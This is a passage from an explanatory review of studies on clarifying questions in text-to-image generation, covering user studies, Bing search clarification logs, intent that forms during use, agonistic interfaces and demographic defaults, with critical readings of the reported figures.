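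Whether stopping at that point is a mistake depends on how much effort a question takes the user. For the version trained with impatient users, the skipped questions would have recovered a little under 3 points each, compared with an average of almost 7 per question when it asked about every hidden detail. An illustrator who had learned most of what the client wanted might reasonably stop there too. But the model had no information about the user's effort, so if it stopped at a sensible point, it did so by luck. Subtracting a small amount from the reward for each question, or for each word the user has to read and write, would give it an incentive to learn when to stop.

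### Planning ahead and changing the form of a question

A-MPQC accounts for both the sequence of questions and the effort of answering them. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from model predictive control, an engineering method for steering machines. A controller plans several moves ahead, makes only the first, then plans again based on the result. Similarly, A-MPQC plans a series of questions, asks one, and revises the rest based on the answer. In the example with four purposes, planning two questions ahead shows that asking about the purpose is worthwhile, while planning only one ahead does not.

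When users reject questions, A-MPQC also shifts towards types of question that take less effort to answer. For an advertising banner, it might begin with "What mood should the banner have?" If the user rejects that, it could ask "Should it look playful?", which needs only a yes or a no.

Wang and colleagues tested A-MPQC, which needs no training, on designing web pages and advertising banners. Its designs matched the simulated user's intent better than those of systems that always asked open questions or always offered multiple choice, and it put less of a burden on the user. However, a language model played the user and also estimated the effort, so the lower burden is a prediction about people. A language model doesn't get tired, and its estimate could easily miss what annoys someone in the middle of a task.

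Training with a reward for recovered details led Qwen3-8B to ask longer and broader questions, while A-MPQC, which counts effort, moves towards shorter and narrower ones. Which is better depends on how much more effort an open question takes to answer. Settling a detail with eight equally likely values takes three yes-or-no questions, while a single open question could settle it at once. The open question is better if it takes as much effort as two yes-or-no questions, but if it takes as much as four, the short questions are better, provided that the user answers all three.

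When a user rejects a question, the reason is ambiguous. If they found it too hard to answer, an easier version will help. If they don't care about the detail, such as the mood of a banner, an easier version will waste their time again, and the system should move on to another detail.

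## Whether people get better images and accept being asked

Three studies of clarifying questions involved people instead of simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues gave people a photograph to reproduce and counted how many questions they were willing to answer. Wen and colleagues had people design something of their own and rate how well the system helped. Hahn and colleagues surveyed regular users of image generators about features that existed only as mock-ups. Evidence also comes from web search, where millions of people have seen clarifying questions outside any experiment.

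### Reproducing a photograph

Pranav M R and colleagues preregistered their study. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and typed a prompt for it. A model then asked up to 15 questions about the picture, one at a time, and the participant could stop after any of them. After the questions ended, an image generator drew a picture from a description that the model wrote and the participant did not see. Participants could not revise the result.

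Each person completed six rounds, three with the trained version of Qwen3-8B and three with the untrained version, in random order. Both versions asked a new question after every answer, so only the participant could end the questioning early.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned $12 an hour and were promised a bonus that depended on how closely each picture matched its photograph, but everyone received the $2 bonus. The analysis covers 76 of the 79 participants and 456 rounds. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who finished in under 30 minutes but lowered the limit to 25, which affected three people.

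People gave a median of three answers per round, and in at least a quarter of rounds they answered one question or none. The table gives averages per round. Tokens are the words and word fragments the model produces, including reasoning the participant doesn't see.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
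| Tokens produced by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to a full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

People answered about two fewer questions with the trained version than with the untrained one and finished 94 seconds sooner, but they read and wrote more. After statistical adjustment, the trained version's questions were 21 words longer and people's answers were 17 words longer. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones, such as "What specific details should be included for the buildings". A typical question from the untrained version was "What color are the lanterns?" People tended to reply to the trained version in full sentences and to the untrained one in fragments like "Brown table".

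Some of the time saved may be waiting time. The untrained version produced about 2,900 more tokens per round, nearly all of them hidden reasoning. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, this would account for 29 of the 94 seconds.

It is also unclear why people answered fewer of the trained version's questions, because the researchers did not ask them. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which fits the better results. But a long question about several details also takes more effort to answer, and some participants may have stopped for that reason.

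The gains in the last two rows compare the final result with the participant's first prompt, or with a picture generated from it. Training nearly doubled both gains, and the differences were statistically significant but small. The two versions differ by 0.0075 in picture similarity, on a scale where identical pictures score 1, and nobody checked whether a person would notice such a difference. The first prompts were already long, so the questions had less to add than they would after a short prompt such as "a family having breakfast". With both versions, the final descriptions scored lower than the first prompts on a measure that compares the text directly with the photograph, though the drop was smaller with the trained version.

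The advantage of training also depended on how many questions people answered. The trained version did significantly better on all four similarity measures in rounds with three to five answers, but on none of them in rounds with one answer or none. A system whose users rarely answer more than one question might therefore gain little from this training.

The study measured neither satisfaction nor mental effort, and the researchers warn that fewer answers and shorter rounds do not show that the task felt easier. Participants received a base payment for finishing and a bonus for a close match, which gave them reasons both to hurry and to take care. Someone making a birthday card for a friend has neither incentive, and might answer fewer questions or many more.

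The photograph stayed on the screen, so participants could look up almost any answer. Someone with only a rough idea of a breakfast scene can't do that. The study also compared only two ways of asking, with no condition in which people saw a first picture and corrected it, so it cannot show that asking works better than revising.

### Designing something of their own

Wen and colleagues compared clarifying questions with ordinary prompt revision. They assigned each of 128 people on Prolific one of eight kinds of task, such as a logo, a poster or a room interior, and let them decide what to make. Half used APE, which asks multiple-choice questions with pictures as options, while the other half wrote and rewrote their own prompts. Everyone had up to 15 minutes and could stop as soon as they were satisfied.

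Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 four aspects of how well the system had helped them. The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because no standard one exists for this purpose.

| What the ratings cover | Own prompts | APE |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to get the desired result | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Telling the system what they wanted | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Being clear about their intent and judging the result against it | 3.88 | 4.91 |
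| Overall support for what they had in mind | 4.81 | 5.59 |
| Sum | 18.23 | 21.84 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The sum is 19.8 percent higher for APE, which Wen and colleagues report as the increase in perceived alignment. This percentage is a little arbitrary because the lowest possible sum is 4, not 0. Measured from 4, the increase would be 25 percent. APE's average lead of 0.9 points on a seven-point scale is a clearer measure.

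The ratings also mix the quality of the picture with the experience of making it. A participant might give APE a high score for helping them explain what they wanted, even if the picture was disappointing. No independent judges compared the pictures, and this would have been hard because only the participants knew what they had in mind. Each participant used only one system, so none of them could say which of the two they preferred.

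Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these, but APE could still have added a burden too small for the study to detect. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate difference, and their stricter threshold for multiple comparisons lowers that chance.

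Still, a large burden would probably have shown up. Yet participants rated only 53 percent of APE's questions as useful, so of the roughly 10.6 questions each person answered, about five did not seem useful to them. Wen and colleagues point out that such questions may still have narrowed the design. Most questions took only a click to answer. A few participants complained that the sequence was long, and one wrote, "I wish it was easier to go back though or to skip a question."

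APE may help beginners most, although the evidence is weak. Among people who used image generators less than once a week, the sum of the ratings was 17.56 with their own prompts and 21.86 with APE, a difference of 4.3 points. Among weekly users, it was 19.73 and 21.80, a difference of 2.1. Only 35 people across both groups were weekly users, and the benefit did not depend significantly on experience.

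Several participants commented that the questions made them think about things they had not considered. One wrote, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that". Another said the questions helped "in getting the creativity flowing". Wen and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and APE's method assumes that people already have these preferences. Another participant liked seeing and editing the list of requirements before the system drew anything, because it showed whether the system had understood.

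People who wrote their own prompts had different complaints. Some found that adding detail did not help or made the picture worse. One was "only about 65 percent satisfied" because they could get the right kind of picture but could not perfect it.

### What regular users expect

Hahn and colleagues asked 143 people whether features like these would help them. All used image generators at least monthly, and 65 percent used them at least weekly. They lived in North America, spoke fluent English and were paid to take the survey. The sample leaves out people who tried an image generator once and gave up, and they may need the most help.

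Participants saw an illustration and a short explanation of each feature. The example clarifying question was whether a cat was playing with a ball of wool or a tennis ball. The other two features were parts of the belief graph, one showing the objects in the picture and the other showing how they relate. Participants then said how likely each feature was to help their current work and how soon it would be of value.

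| Feature | Could help (%) | Likely to help (%) | Very likely to help (%) | Total (%) | Value very soon or at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 31.5 | 37.8 | 21.7 | 91.0 | 57.7 |
| Graph of objects | 35.0 | 32.9 | 20.3 | 88.2 | 49.6 |
| Graph of relations | 37.1 | 28.7 | 20.3 | 86.1 | 41.8 |

The claim that over 90 percent of respondents expected clarifying questions to help includes those who chose "could help", the middle of five options, which someone with no firm opinion might well choose. If only "likely" and "very likely" count, the figures are 59.5 percent for clarifying questions, 53.2 percent for the graph of objects and 49.0 percent for the graph of relations.

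The paper's abstract states the results more strongly than the main text does. The abstract reports that at least 90 percent of participants "found these agents and their belief graphs helpful". The main text more accurately reports that over 90 percent "expect" clarifications to be helpful, and gives about 85 percent for belief graphs. Neither graph reaches 90 percent, even when the "could help" answers are counted. None of the participants had used the features, so they could not have found them helpful in practice.

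People's expectations poorly predict how they will react to the tenth question in a row. Participants saw one example, a sensible question with two short options. They did not have to wait for the system to generate it, and they saw no dull or repetitive questions, so they may have imagined a much better assistant than the one they would get.

The survey is better evidence that current image generators frustrate people. Fifty-five percent reported frequent or very frequent frustration at having to revise a prompt many times. About 69 percent were at least occasionally frustrated by wrong assumptions about details they had left out. (The text of the paper gives 60 percent, but the published breakdown adds up to 69.) Clarifying questions could reduce both problems, but each question adds a step, and the survey did not ask people whether they would rather answer three questions or correct a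 picture three times.

### Questions that searchers can ignore

Microsoft's search engine Bing shows some users a clarifying question between the search box and the results, with up to five answers to click. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied 74.6 million displays of these questions, covering more than 5.5 million different queries. The users were searching for their own purposes and were not paid.

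The researchers report only how each group of questions compares with the average click rate, without giving that rate. Their figures therefore show which questions attracted more responses, but not how often searchers responded.

People clicked answers to specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", far more often than answers to general ones. Bing often asked "What would you like to know about...?", which fits almost any query, but relatively few people clicked an answer. Click rates differed by as much as 500 percent between question patterns. The number of answers offered hardly mattered. Click rates were 5 percent below average for questions with two answers and 3 to 5 percent above average for those with three, four or five.

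Zamani and colleagues also trained a model to choose among several questions for the same query. In a test on recorded clicks, the questions it chose had a click rate 92 percent higher than that of questions chosen by an earlier method. Since the queries were the same, the difference must come from the questions and their answer options rather than the kind of search.

People were also about twice as likely to click an answer when the query was faceted as when it was ambiguous. A faceted query has one meaning but several aspects that might interest the searcher, much like an underspecified prompt. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous query is often far more common than the others. The top results usually cover that meaning, so most searchers don't need the question. Similarly, most users don't need a question about an image prompt when the generator's default is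 what they want.

Queries phrased as full questions had a click rate 64 percent higher than other queries. This is encouraging for image generation, where people often write in phrases or sentences. However, *MIMICS* (2020), a collection of Bing data on clarifying questions, shows that clicks increased with query length, while the quality of the clarifying questions did not necessarily increase. Such comparisons therefore call for caution, because people who type long queries may behave differently from people who type two words.

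The logs provide less evidence about satisfaction. Zamani and colleagues counted a searcher as dissatisfied if they left a result almost immediately or soon typed a similar query. Sessions where people used the clarifying question had 16.6 percent less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall. The researchers note that this comparison is unfair because Bing shows no question for many queries. People who clicked an answer may also have happened to get a question that suited them.

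For the same reason, the figure can't show how much harm a poor question does. A person who reads one and scrolls past it does not count as having used it. *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) cites earlier work to warn that clarification can be cumbersome and carries a higher risk of dissatisfaction, but does not measure this. It trains a model to predict from the query and the results how much people will engage with a question. A search engine could use that prediction to decide whether to display the question.

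Poor questions may do more harm in image generation than in web search, because they are harder to avoid. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search through dialogue, notes that users of a web search engine can skip a clarification and go straight to the results. In the study with photographs, people could also decline to answer, but they had to end the questioning before they could see any picture. A voice assistant has a similar problem, because it has to either ask or answer. According to the survey, it should decide which to do at every step.

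The same survey describes research on written conversations in which people reply in their own time. Most clarifying questions in these conversations were meant to resolve an ambiguity, and the person who made the original request was very likely to answer these. On Bing, however, ambiguous queries received the fewest clicks. The difference may be that people in the conversations had no ready list of results to use instead. If so, image users might be more willing than searchers to answer, at least when the alternative is a long wait for a picture that may be wrong.

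An image generator could also imitate the layout of a search page. Hahn and colleagues propose an interface that immediately generates a first set of pictures from the prompt and displays clarifying questions beside them. The user may not want any of these pictures, but can see them without answering a question, and can ignore the questions if one of the pictures is good enough. The researchers have published only a sketch of this interface, so nobody knows how often people would answer the questions.

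### Number, quality and form of questions

People answered far more questions with APE than in the study with photographs, but they also saw more pictures along the way.

| System | Form of answer | Questions answered | Finished pictures | Questions per finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Typed | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Typed | 4.9 | 1 | 4.9 |
| APE | Mostly clicked | 10.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

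In all three cases, people answered between two and five questions for each finished picture. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks, payments and time limits differed. But it suggests that a system should not rely on getting 15 answers before it draws anything, as it did from the simulated users in Hahn and colleagues' tests. It also suggests that people may answer more questions in total if they can see the results of their answers.

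People's tolerance for questions also depends on how good the questions are. The strongest evidence comes from search, where a better question for the same query attracted many more clicks. For image generation, Hahn and colleagues had people check about 8,000 questions from each of their three agents for faults that might disturb a user, and they found faults in at most 14 percent. At that rate, a session of 15 questions would contain about two faulty ones, and if faults occur independently, only about one session in ten would have none.

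Ag1, the agent that scores items in the belief graph, tended to ask questions that gained no new information. In one conversation, it asked whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. Ag2 and Ag3, which give a language model more freedom in writing questions, tended to ask questions that were too long. The paid raters were reading conversations with a simulated user, and people who have to answer a redundant question themselves may mind it more than the raters did.

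None of these studies put the same question to people in different forms, such as open, multiple-choice and with pictures, so the separate effect of form remains unknown. APE's participants tolerated many useless questions when they could answer each with one click, while participants in Li and colleagues' small study of APPO disliked how many clarifying questions they had to answer. Yet people gave long typed answers to the trained version of Qwen3-8B and still finished sooner. A long open question may therefore be acceptable if it replaces several short ones.

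Letting users skip a question is probably worthwhile, whatever form the question takes. APE's users asked for this option, and Bing's users have it by default. Ending the questions altogether is a poor substitute, because a user who dislikes one question also misses any useful ones that would have followed.

The biggest gap in the evidence is long-term use in a real product. Participants spent about 25 minutes in the APE study and a median of 53 minutes in the study with photographs, and were paid for finishing. Neither study could show whether people who at first enjoy being asked about details such as lighting would still enjoy it after weeks of use, or how many people would quit at the first question.

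A company with a working image generator could find out by randomly assigning some users to a version that asks questions and comparing them with the rest after a few months. The comparison would have to include everyone in both groups, because covering only the people who chose to answer would repeat the flaw in Bing's 16.6 percent figure. Useful measures would include how often people abandon a request, how many corrections they make before downloading an image, and whether they turn the questions off.

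## Whether there is a definite intent to recover

Most tests of these systems assume that the user already wants something definite and has left it out of the prompt. Someone who types "a family having breakfast" may never have thought about the tablecloth, or may start to care about it only after seeing a blue one.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and separates three situations that look alike from outside. When intent is underexpressed, the user has an oak table in mind but hasn't said so. When it is underconstrained, any table will do. When it is indeterminate, the user hasn't yet decided what kind of table they want, but would accept some and reject others on seeing them. The idea of indeterminate intent comes partly from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people commit to a goal before they have settled the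 details.

A clarifying question about the table helps in the first situation and wastes time in the second. In the third, an open question gets a vague reply, though pictures of tables might help the user form a preference. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm ones, so they treat a user who clicks "oak" on a whim the same as a furniture seller who needs oak. The review classifies the assumptions about users built into each system's design, so it does not show how common each situation is.

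### Intent that forms along the way

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated user for the third situation. This user has a tree of requirements, from broad to specific, and can express only the ones it has already discovered. A response from the system permanently reveals a new requirement if that requirement lies directly below a discovered one in the tree and the response either asks about it specifically or shows something that satisfies it.

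Suppose the simulated user knows that breakfast should be outdoors and has "on a balcony" below that in its tree. The question "Where outdoors?" gets a vague answer. A draft with a balcony, or the question "On a balcony?", reveals the requirement, and the user can ask for it from then on. Near misses, such as gardens and beaches, also count a little, so several of them may eventually reveal it too.

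Kim and colleagues trained small language models with a reward for each newly discovered requirement and a penalty for long responses. One task was drawing in SVG, a format that describes a picture as code. The best of the trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6 for discovery on this task, up from 45.6 before training. Instructing the untrained model to help users discover what they wanted lowered its score to 40.0, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer.

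That last result follows largely from the design of the test, since these simulated users cannot answer an open question about anything they have not yet discovered. In tests with a reference image, simulated users can answer any question the picture covers. Each type of test therefore gives one method a built-in advantage.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people complete writing tasks with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model and 72 percent for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between the trained and untrained models.

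Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference. This supports the assumption that people's wishes become more specific as they go along, at least in writing, but it does not show whether the wishes existed beforehand. Someone with an unspoken preference for balconies and someone who adopted the first suggestion would both move from "outdoors" to "on a balcony" without reversing anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the first case, discovery. In the second, which they call construction, the system has more influence over what the user comes to want.

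A hidden target exists for a test to score against only if users discover their intent rather than construct it, and even then the target is harder to reach. People's use of APE fits both accounts. One participant said a question made them realise they cared about the lighting, and Wen and colleagues found that people mostly answered one visual query after another at first and turned to generating pictures in later rounds.

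### Confronting users with other interpretations

Agonistic image generation, proposed in 2025, rejects the idea that a system should only serve the user's intention. Its designers argue that pictures of people and events are part of political struggles over how to see them, and that a system that gives users what they expect leaves their assumptions unexamined. The name comes from agonistic pluralism, a political theory that sees conflict between views as a healthy part of democracy.

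The proposal also responds to a controversy in early 2024, when critics attacked Google's Gemini for adding ethnic diversity to pictures where it made no historical sense, including pictures of Nazi soldiers. The researchers blame the silent imposition of a standard of diversity and propose open disagreement instead.

Their interface works as follows:

1. The user types a prompt, such as "the signing of the Declaration of Independence".
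2. A language model guesses what the user is picturing, and the system looks in Wikipedia for interpretations that challenge it.
3. The user sees a list of these interpretations, each with a description, a small picture and the Wikipedia page and section it came from.
4. Clicking on one opens a justification of the form "You may assume X, but Y". The button to accept it appears only after three seconds, to encourage the user to read.
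5. After accepting an interpretation, the user can edit its description and generate pictures from it.

One participant who chose this prompt had imagined white men like Thomas Jefferson around a table. When the interface offered Haiti's declaration of independence, the participant realised that many nations have one.

The researchers tested the interface with 29 students at one American university. Each student picked a subject related to identity, politics or history and used a standard interface to make a collage of ten pictures that represented all its relevant aspects. The students then tried to improve the collage with three other interfaces, in varying order. The "diverse" one had a language model add the descent and gender of every person in a prompt, using an instruction that reportedly leaked from OpenAI's DALL-E. The "reformulative" one suggested more detailed prompts for the user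 to choose from and edit.

| Interface | Rethinking (1–5) | Appropriateness (1–5) | Control (1–5) | Added pictures the user already intended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.03 | 3.31 | 3.03 | 98 |
| Diverse | 1.48 | 3.07 | 2.59 | 95 |
| Reformulative | 1.93 | 3.93 | 3.79 | 90 |
| Agonistic | 2.97 | 3.83 | 3.90 | 67 |

The "rethinking" score measures how strongly participants agreed that an interface had made them rethink their mental picture of the subject. The agonistic interface had a significantly higher rethinking score than the other three, and its ratings for appropriateness and control did not differ significantly from those of the reformulative interface.

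The last column shows why people added each picture, as classified by the researchers from the interviews. The agonistic interface broadened people's ideas much more often than it substantially changed or corrected them. With it, 11 percent of the added pictures reminded people of something they had forgotten, and 19 percent showed another interpretation that they accepted as valid. Another 4 percent led them to notice an error or substantially change their mind. Each person using this interface replaced 3.1 pictures on average, or about 90 in total across all participants, so the 4 percent amounts to three or four pictures.

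The most useful result is the contrast with the diverse interface. Both interfaces produced pictures of people from varied backgrounds, but participants found the diverse interface's pictures inauthentic and sometimes historically wrong. They were more willing to accept variety when the interface gave a source and a reason for it.

The agonistic interface differed from the reformulative one in its sources, its contrary framing and its delay, so the study cannot show which of these caused the rethinking. The task also rewarded breadth, since a collage of "all relevant aspects" encourages interpretations that would be useless to someone who needs one picture. Participants rated each interface immediately after using it, so it is unknown whether their new ideas lasted.

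### Purposes, time and unrequested challenge

People who favour recovering intent can reply that most users have a job to finish. A teacher who needs a picture of the American signing for tomorrow's worksheet has no use for Haiti's declaration, however interesting. The students, by contrast, had about an hour, were paid and chose subjects that interested them. In everyday use, the three-second delay would matter less than the effort of reading several interpretations and judging whether any is relevant.

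Challenging users without being asked can also be paternalistic, because the system decides that their view needs correcting. The phrase "You may assume" attributes a language model's guess to the user. An early version of the interface asked users to describe their own mental image, but the researchers found this too cumbersome and dropped it. In the final version, a user who had Haiti in mind could be corrected for an assumption they never made. One participant said the interface "would sometimes hit a home run, sometimes wildly off track".

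A defender of the agonistic approach could answer that a standard interface also influences users. When it shows a picture of white men around a table, it doesn't tell users that this is one interpretation among several. This is a good reason to show other interpretations, but a much weaker reason to make people wait before they can use them.

Studies of designers suggest that having their ideas challenged helps some people and hinders others. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) compared three ways for 45 design students to review their own proposals. Students who worked through a framework of objections from people affected by the design reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those who reviewed their work unaided. The benefit does not depend on AI, since it appeared both when an AI agent raised the objections and when students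 followed written instructions.

In *Drag or Traction* (2026), six designers worked with AI output that the researchers had deliberately fragmented, delayed or made ambiguous. Some found these obstacles "liberating", while others found that they only slowed the work. Six people are too few to estimate how common each reaction is, but the split is a reason to make such obstacles optional, for example with a button that shows other interpretations. However, people who are surest of their assumptions are probably the least likely to press it.

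### When the prompt doesn't say who people are

The dispute matters most for prompts about people. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a boss addressing workers". English lets the writer leave out the boss's gender, but most pictures will show one. Prompts can leave out cultural details too. A picture of "a man counting money in a car" needs a currency and a side for the steering wheel. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that a generator will probably fill such gaps with correlations from its training data, and so repeat stereotypes.

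Users often don't state their intent on these points. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants described or sketched what they expected before seeing any pictures, and they rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity. They may have had no preference, or they may have assumed something they would notice only if it were missing. A system can respond in at least four ways, each of which puts different people's preferences first.

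**Using a default** is the fastest option, and if the default suits most users, few have to correct it. But defaults about people are not neutral. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Both generators showed strong skews in gender, race and skin tone, but the skews differed, so a user's choice of generator partly determines who appears in the picture.

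Defaults also affect objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) reports that when a prompt mentions no group of people, the objects in the image most resemble those from prompts that mention middle-aged, white or male people. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) describes images from prompts with no cultural wording as culturally neutral, although the same generators depict specific cultures when the prompt names them. The two findings may be compatible, because a kitchen that seems to belong to no culture may simply be the kind the viewer is used to. Defaults serve users who want images like those in the training data.

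Hutchinson and colleagues describe "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", in which a request for "a boss" returns a set of different-looking bosses. They also describe "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", in which the picture stays as vague as the prompt, for example by using stick figures or showing people from behind. This avoids a choice about the boss's face, but a furniture catalogue can't use stick figures, and even a stick-figure drawing of a family meal has to show either forks or chopsticks.

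Training can increase variety considerably. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 16 pictures of a "bookkeeper" from the generator FLUX.1-dev before and after such training:

| Apparent group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12 | 7 |
| Black | 0 | 2 |
| Asian | 0 | 3 |
| Indian | 0 | 1 |
| Latino | 4 | 3 |
| Women | 13 | 7 |
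| Men | 3 | 9 |

A program guesses the race and gender labels from faces, so the labels describe only appearance. In a separate check with another generator, this kind of training did not make people appear more often in pictures of landscapes, food and other subjects without people.

Varying the images serves people whom the default would leave out, including viewers who never typed a prompt. However, somebody has to choose the categories and proportions. A set of bookkeeper images could reflect the profession, the local population or equal shares for every group, and Hutchinson and colleagues leave open which range of possibilities a set should cover. Variety across a set also does little for a user who receives one picture, because that picture is a random member of the set. Some prompts also restrict who can appear, as the complaints about historical pictures from Gemini and the diverse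 interface show.

Asking a question gives the decision to the person who made the request. In TAB's "fairness" prompts, a doctor's sex, age and skin colour are details to settle by asking. But asking about all three for each person in a five-person breakfast scene would take 15 questions, and some users would find a question about skin colour uncomfortable. People rarely have these details in mind, so they might make up an answer on the spot. A broader question, such as "Where does this family live?", could settle the food, the room and the clothes together, though an answer like "London" would leave the family's ethnicity open. Asking also puts the requester's wishes ahead of those of everyone else who will see the picture, and the requester may want the stereotype.

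**One option is to follow the user's history.** *POET* (2025) describes a system that stores a user's satisfaction ratings and rewritten prompts in a profile, which a language model reads before expanding the next prompt. The profile can include preferences about the age and ethnicity of people in the pictures. A user who keeps changing the default family to look like her own could eventually no longer need to. But someone who has just illustrated a book about Vikings might get a fair-haired person when they ask for a bookkeeper. A record of preferences about ethnicity is also sensitive information.

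Another weakness of history is that people's choices may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* said they wanted diverse pictures but often gravitated towards familiar, stereotypical ones. One felt that a stereotyped set of pictures for "a beautiful person" matched their idea of beauty, but called a more diverse set better after seeing it. In the agonistic study, a participant making a collage of "an Arab person" said they would like to include a Sudanese Arab, but left the picture out because it did not resonate with them. A profile built from such choices would reflect what is familiar to the user rather than what the user says is important.

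When a user asks for a family breakfast without stating a purpose, a varied set of images with the assumptions listed beside them seems the best of these options, because the user can see that there is a choice without having to answer a question. Asking a question is more useful when the picture has to represent a particular family or community.

### Testing without a reference image

If some users have no definite intent, similarity to a reference image cannot be the only measure of success. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) tested one method with 15 volunteers on two tasks. In the first, they worked toward a target picture that stayed visible and that the researchers had confirmed the generator could produce. In the second, they had no target and followed their own taste. The second task is closer to ordinary use, but it still assumes that people have clear wishes they have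 not yet put into concrete form.

The first measure is the user's satisfaction with the final image. The user could rate it at the end of the session and again after using it, for example after sending a birthday card. These ratings can miss better alternatives, because a user who is happy with a picture of breakfast in a kitchen may have preferred one on a balcony had they seen it.

Regret covers this blind spot. After the session, the researchers could show the user a set of alternatives $A$ from other systems and ask for ratings $u$ of these and of the final image $y_{\text{final}}$:

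$$\text{regret} = \max_{y \in A \cup \{y_{\text{final}}\}} u(y) - u(y_{\text{final}}).$$

If the kitchen gets 7 out of 10 and the best alternative gets 9, the regret is 2. Adding alternatives can only raise the regret or leave it unchanged, so every system would have to be tested with the same number of them. Seeing the alternatives may also give the user a preference they did not have before.

The range explored could be the average difference between the $n$ pictures the user saw,

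$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - e(a_i)^{\top} e(a_j)\right),$$

where $e(a_i)$ is the embedding of picture $a_i$. A high value isn't always good, since a system could reach it by showing pictures unrelated to the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that too much variety can get in the way of discovering what one wants.

Researchers could check whether a user's view changed by asking them to describe the picture they want before the first image and after the last. The agonistic study similarly had participants revise a short statement about their collage after using each interface, then measured how much the wording changed. This shows the size of an edit but not its importance. One participant, whose family had been strongly affected by the Second World War, deleted only the word "mass" from "mass conflicts" after reading about lesser-known local events, but said it had reconnected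 them with how they think about the war.

None of these measures distinguishes discovering a preference from constructing one. The two-group comparison that could test the influence of APE's options would help here too. One group would see balconies first and the other kitchens. If both groups end up with much the same mix of balcony and kitchen breakfasts, people's preferences probably already existed. If each group stays close to the setting it saw first, the system has shaped what people want, even if both groups are equally satisfied.
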